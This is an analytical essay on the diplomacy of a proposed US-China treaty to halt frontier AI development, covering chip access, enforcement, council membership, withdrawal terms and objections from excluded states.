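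Taiwan is a special problem because Beijing does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that also includes the United States. China tolerates this for reactors, but it might object more strongly to a separate agreement about an industry on which its own AI companies have depended.

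For countries without such leverage, the main reason to join would be access to chips. Under the treaty, only members could own or operate large clusters, and by default AI chips could be sold to other members but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the council's consensus, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. A country that wanted its own chip factories would therefore need permission from both Washington and Beijing.

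States could weaken this incentive by buying chips before they joined, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might do so. Belfield thinks advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within a few years or even months. But this depends on chips continuing to improve, and the two-power treaty would forbid research into better ones. Stockpiling would then be more attractive because stored chips would keep their value for much longer.

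The treaty goes much further than sanctions. If trade restrictions and an appeal to the Security Council failed, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI facilities to stop it from building superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The proposal bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Few governments outside the agreement would accept that training a model counts as an attack. Treaties also cannot normally impose duties on states that have not consented to them, so the members' promise would not give them legal permission to bomb non-members.

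The alternative is to offer states money or technology to join. Scher and colleagues mention security guarantees, shared computing resources and access to AI infrastructure. Belfield would require the international agency to spread the benefits of AI as well as prevent harm, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Technology is harder to share safely than money, because the agreement is meant to control more capable models and larger clusters. Giving a state access to a model on monitored servers would cause fewer problems than giving it a copy, though the state would have to trust that nobody would cut off its access.

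The most valuable thing the founders could offer is a seat on the council. Under the draft agreement, seats are expected to go to states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. A country would therefore have a reason to build up chips and expertise before joining, to improve its claim to a seat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem with its 1967 cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states. An AI treaty could also fix its council's membership in advance, but then a country that became powerful later would have more reason to stay out. If the council grew, each new member could block changes to the limits, and the council was meant to be small so that frequent changes would be easy. Barnett also expects restraint to become harder as more states develop advanced AI, because there will be more of them to satisfy.

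Exit terms also matter to a state deciding whether to join. Under the two-power treaty, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Finke recommends only four months' notice, so that members could respond in time to an outsider that was catching up. The stricter rule makes members less likely to use the treaty's benefits to prepare for a race, but it also makes joining much riskier, especially for a government that cannot vote on amendments.

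### The objections of the excluded

The simplest objection is that two governments would make decisions affecting everyone's safety and economic future. Most members would have no vote on the limits, the budget or whether an attack on a data centre had been justified. The council could invite selected states to its discussions, and every member could attend a review conference every three years, but neither would give them any power. Allies would have little more power in Belfield's joint project, where the United States would probably consult them and then decide. Belfield argues that they would still have influence because they could withdraw their money, chips and experts.

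Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects where power over AI already lies. This explains why the United States and China might accept the council, but it gives other countries less reason to. Their stronger argument is that other countries would gain at least as much as those two from avoiding a catastrophe, which they can do little to prevent on their own.

Critics could also say that the treaty would preserve today's inequality, as many states say the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. It would be fairer than that treaty in one respect, because its ban on training would also apply to the United States and China. But American and Chinese companies would keep the powerful models they already had, and a laboratory in Brazil or Nigeria could not train an equal one while the treaty lasted. The treaty has no end date, so only the two council members could decide when that would change.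 Setting a fixed date for reconsidering the limits, with votes for all members, would partly answer this objection but make the halt less secure.

Belfield accepts that a chip agreement could seem unfair and arrogant, and expects rich importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. The defence is that American export controls already divide the world this way, and that under the agreement excluded states would at least know what they had to do to be let in. The comparison with present policy is fair, but it will not persuade a government that considers that policy illegitimate too.

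A two-power council would be hard to reconcile with what China has said publicly. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing a new AI institution within the United Nations and says that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. If China ran a treaty with the United States alone, it would disappoint the developing countries whose support it has sought. But China holds a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, so it does not reject special rights for great powers in practice. One possible compromise is a body like the IAEA, which reports to the United Nations General Assembly and has a board of 35 states overseeing its work. Most governments would see such a body as more legitimate than a council of two, but Washington and Beijing would have to persuade many more of them each time the limits needed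 to change.
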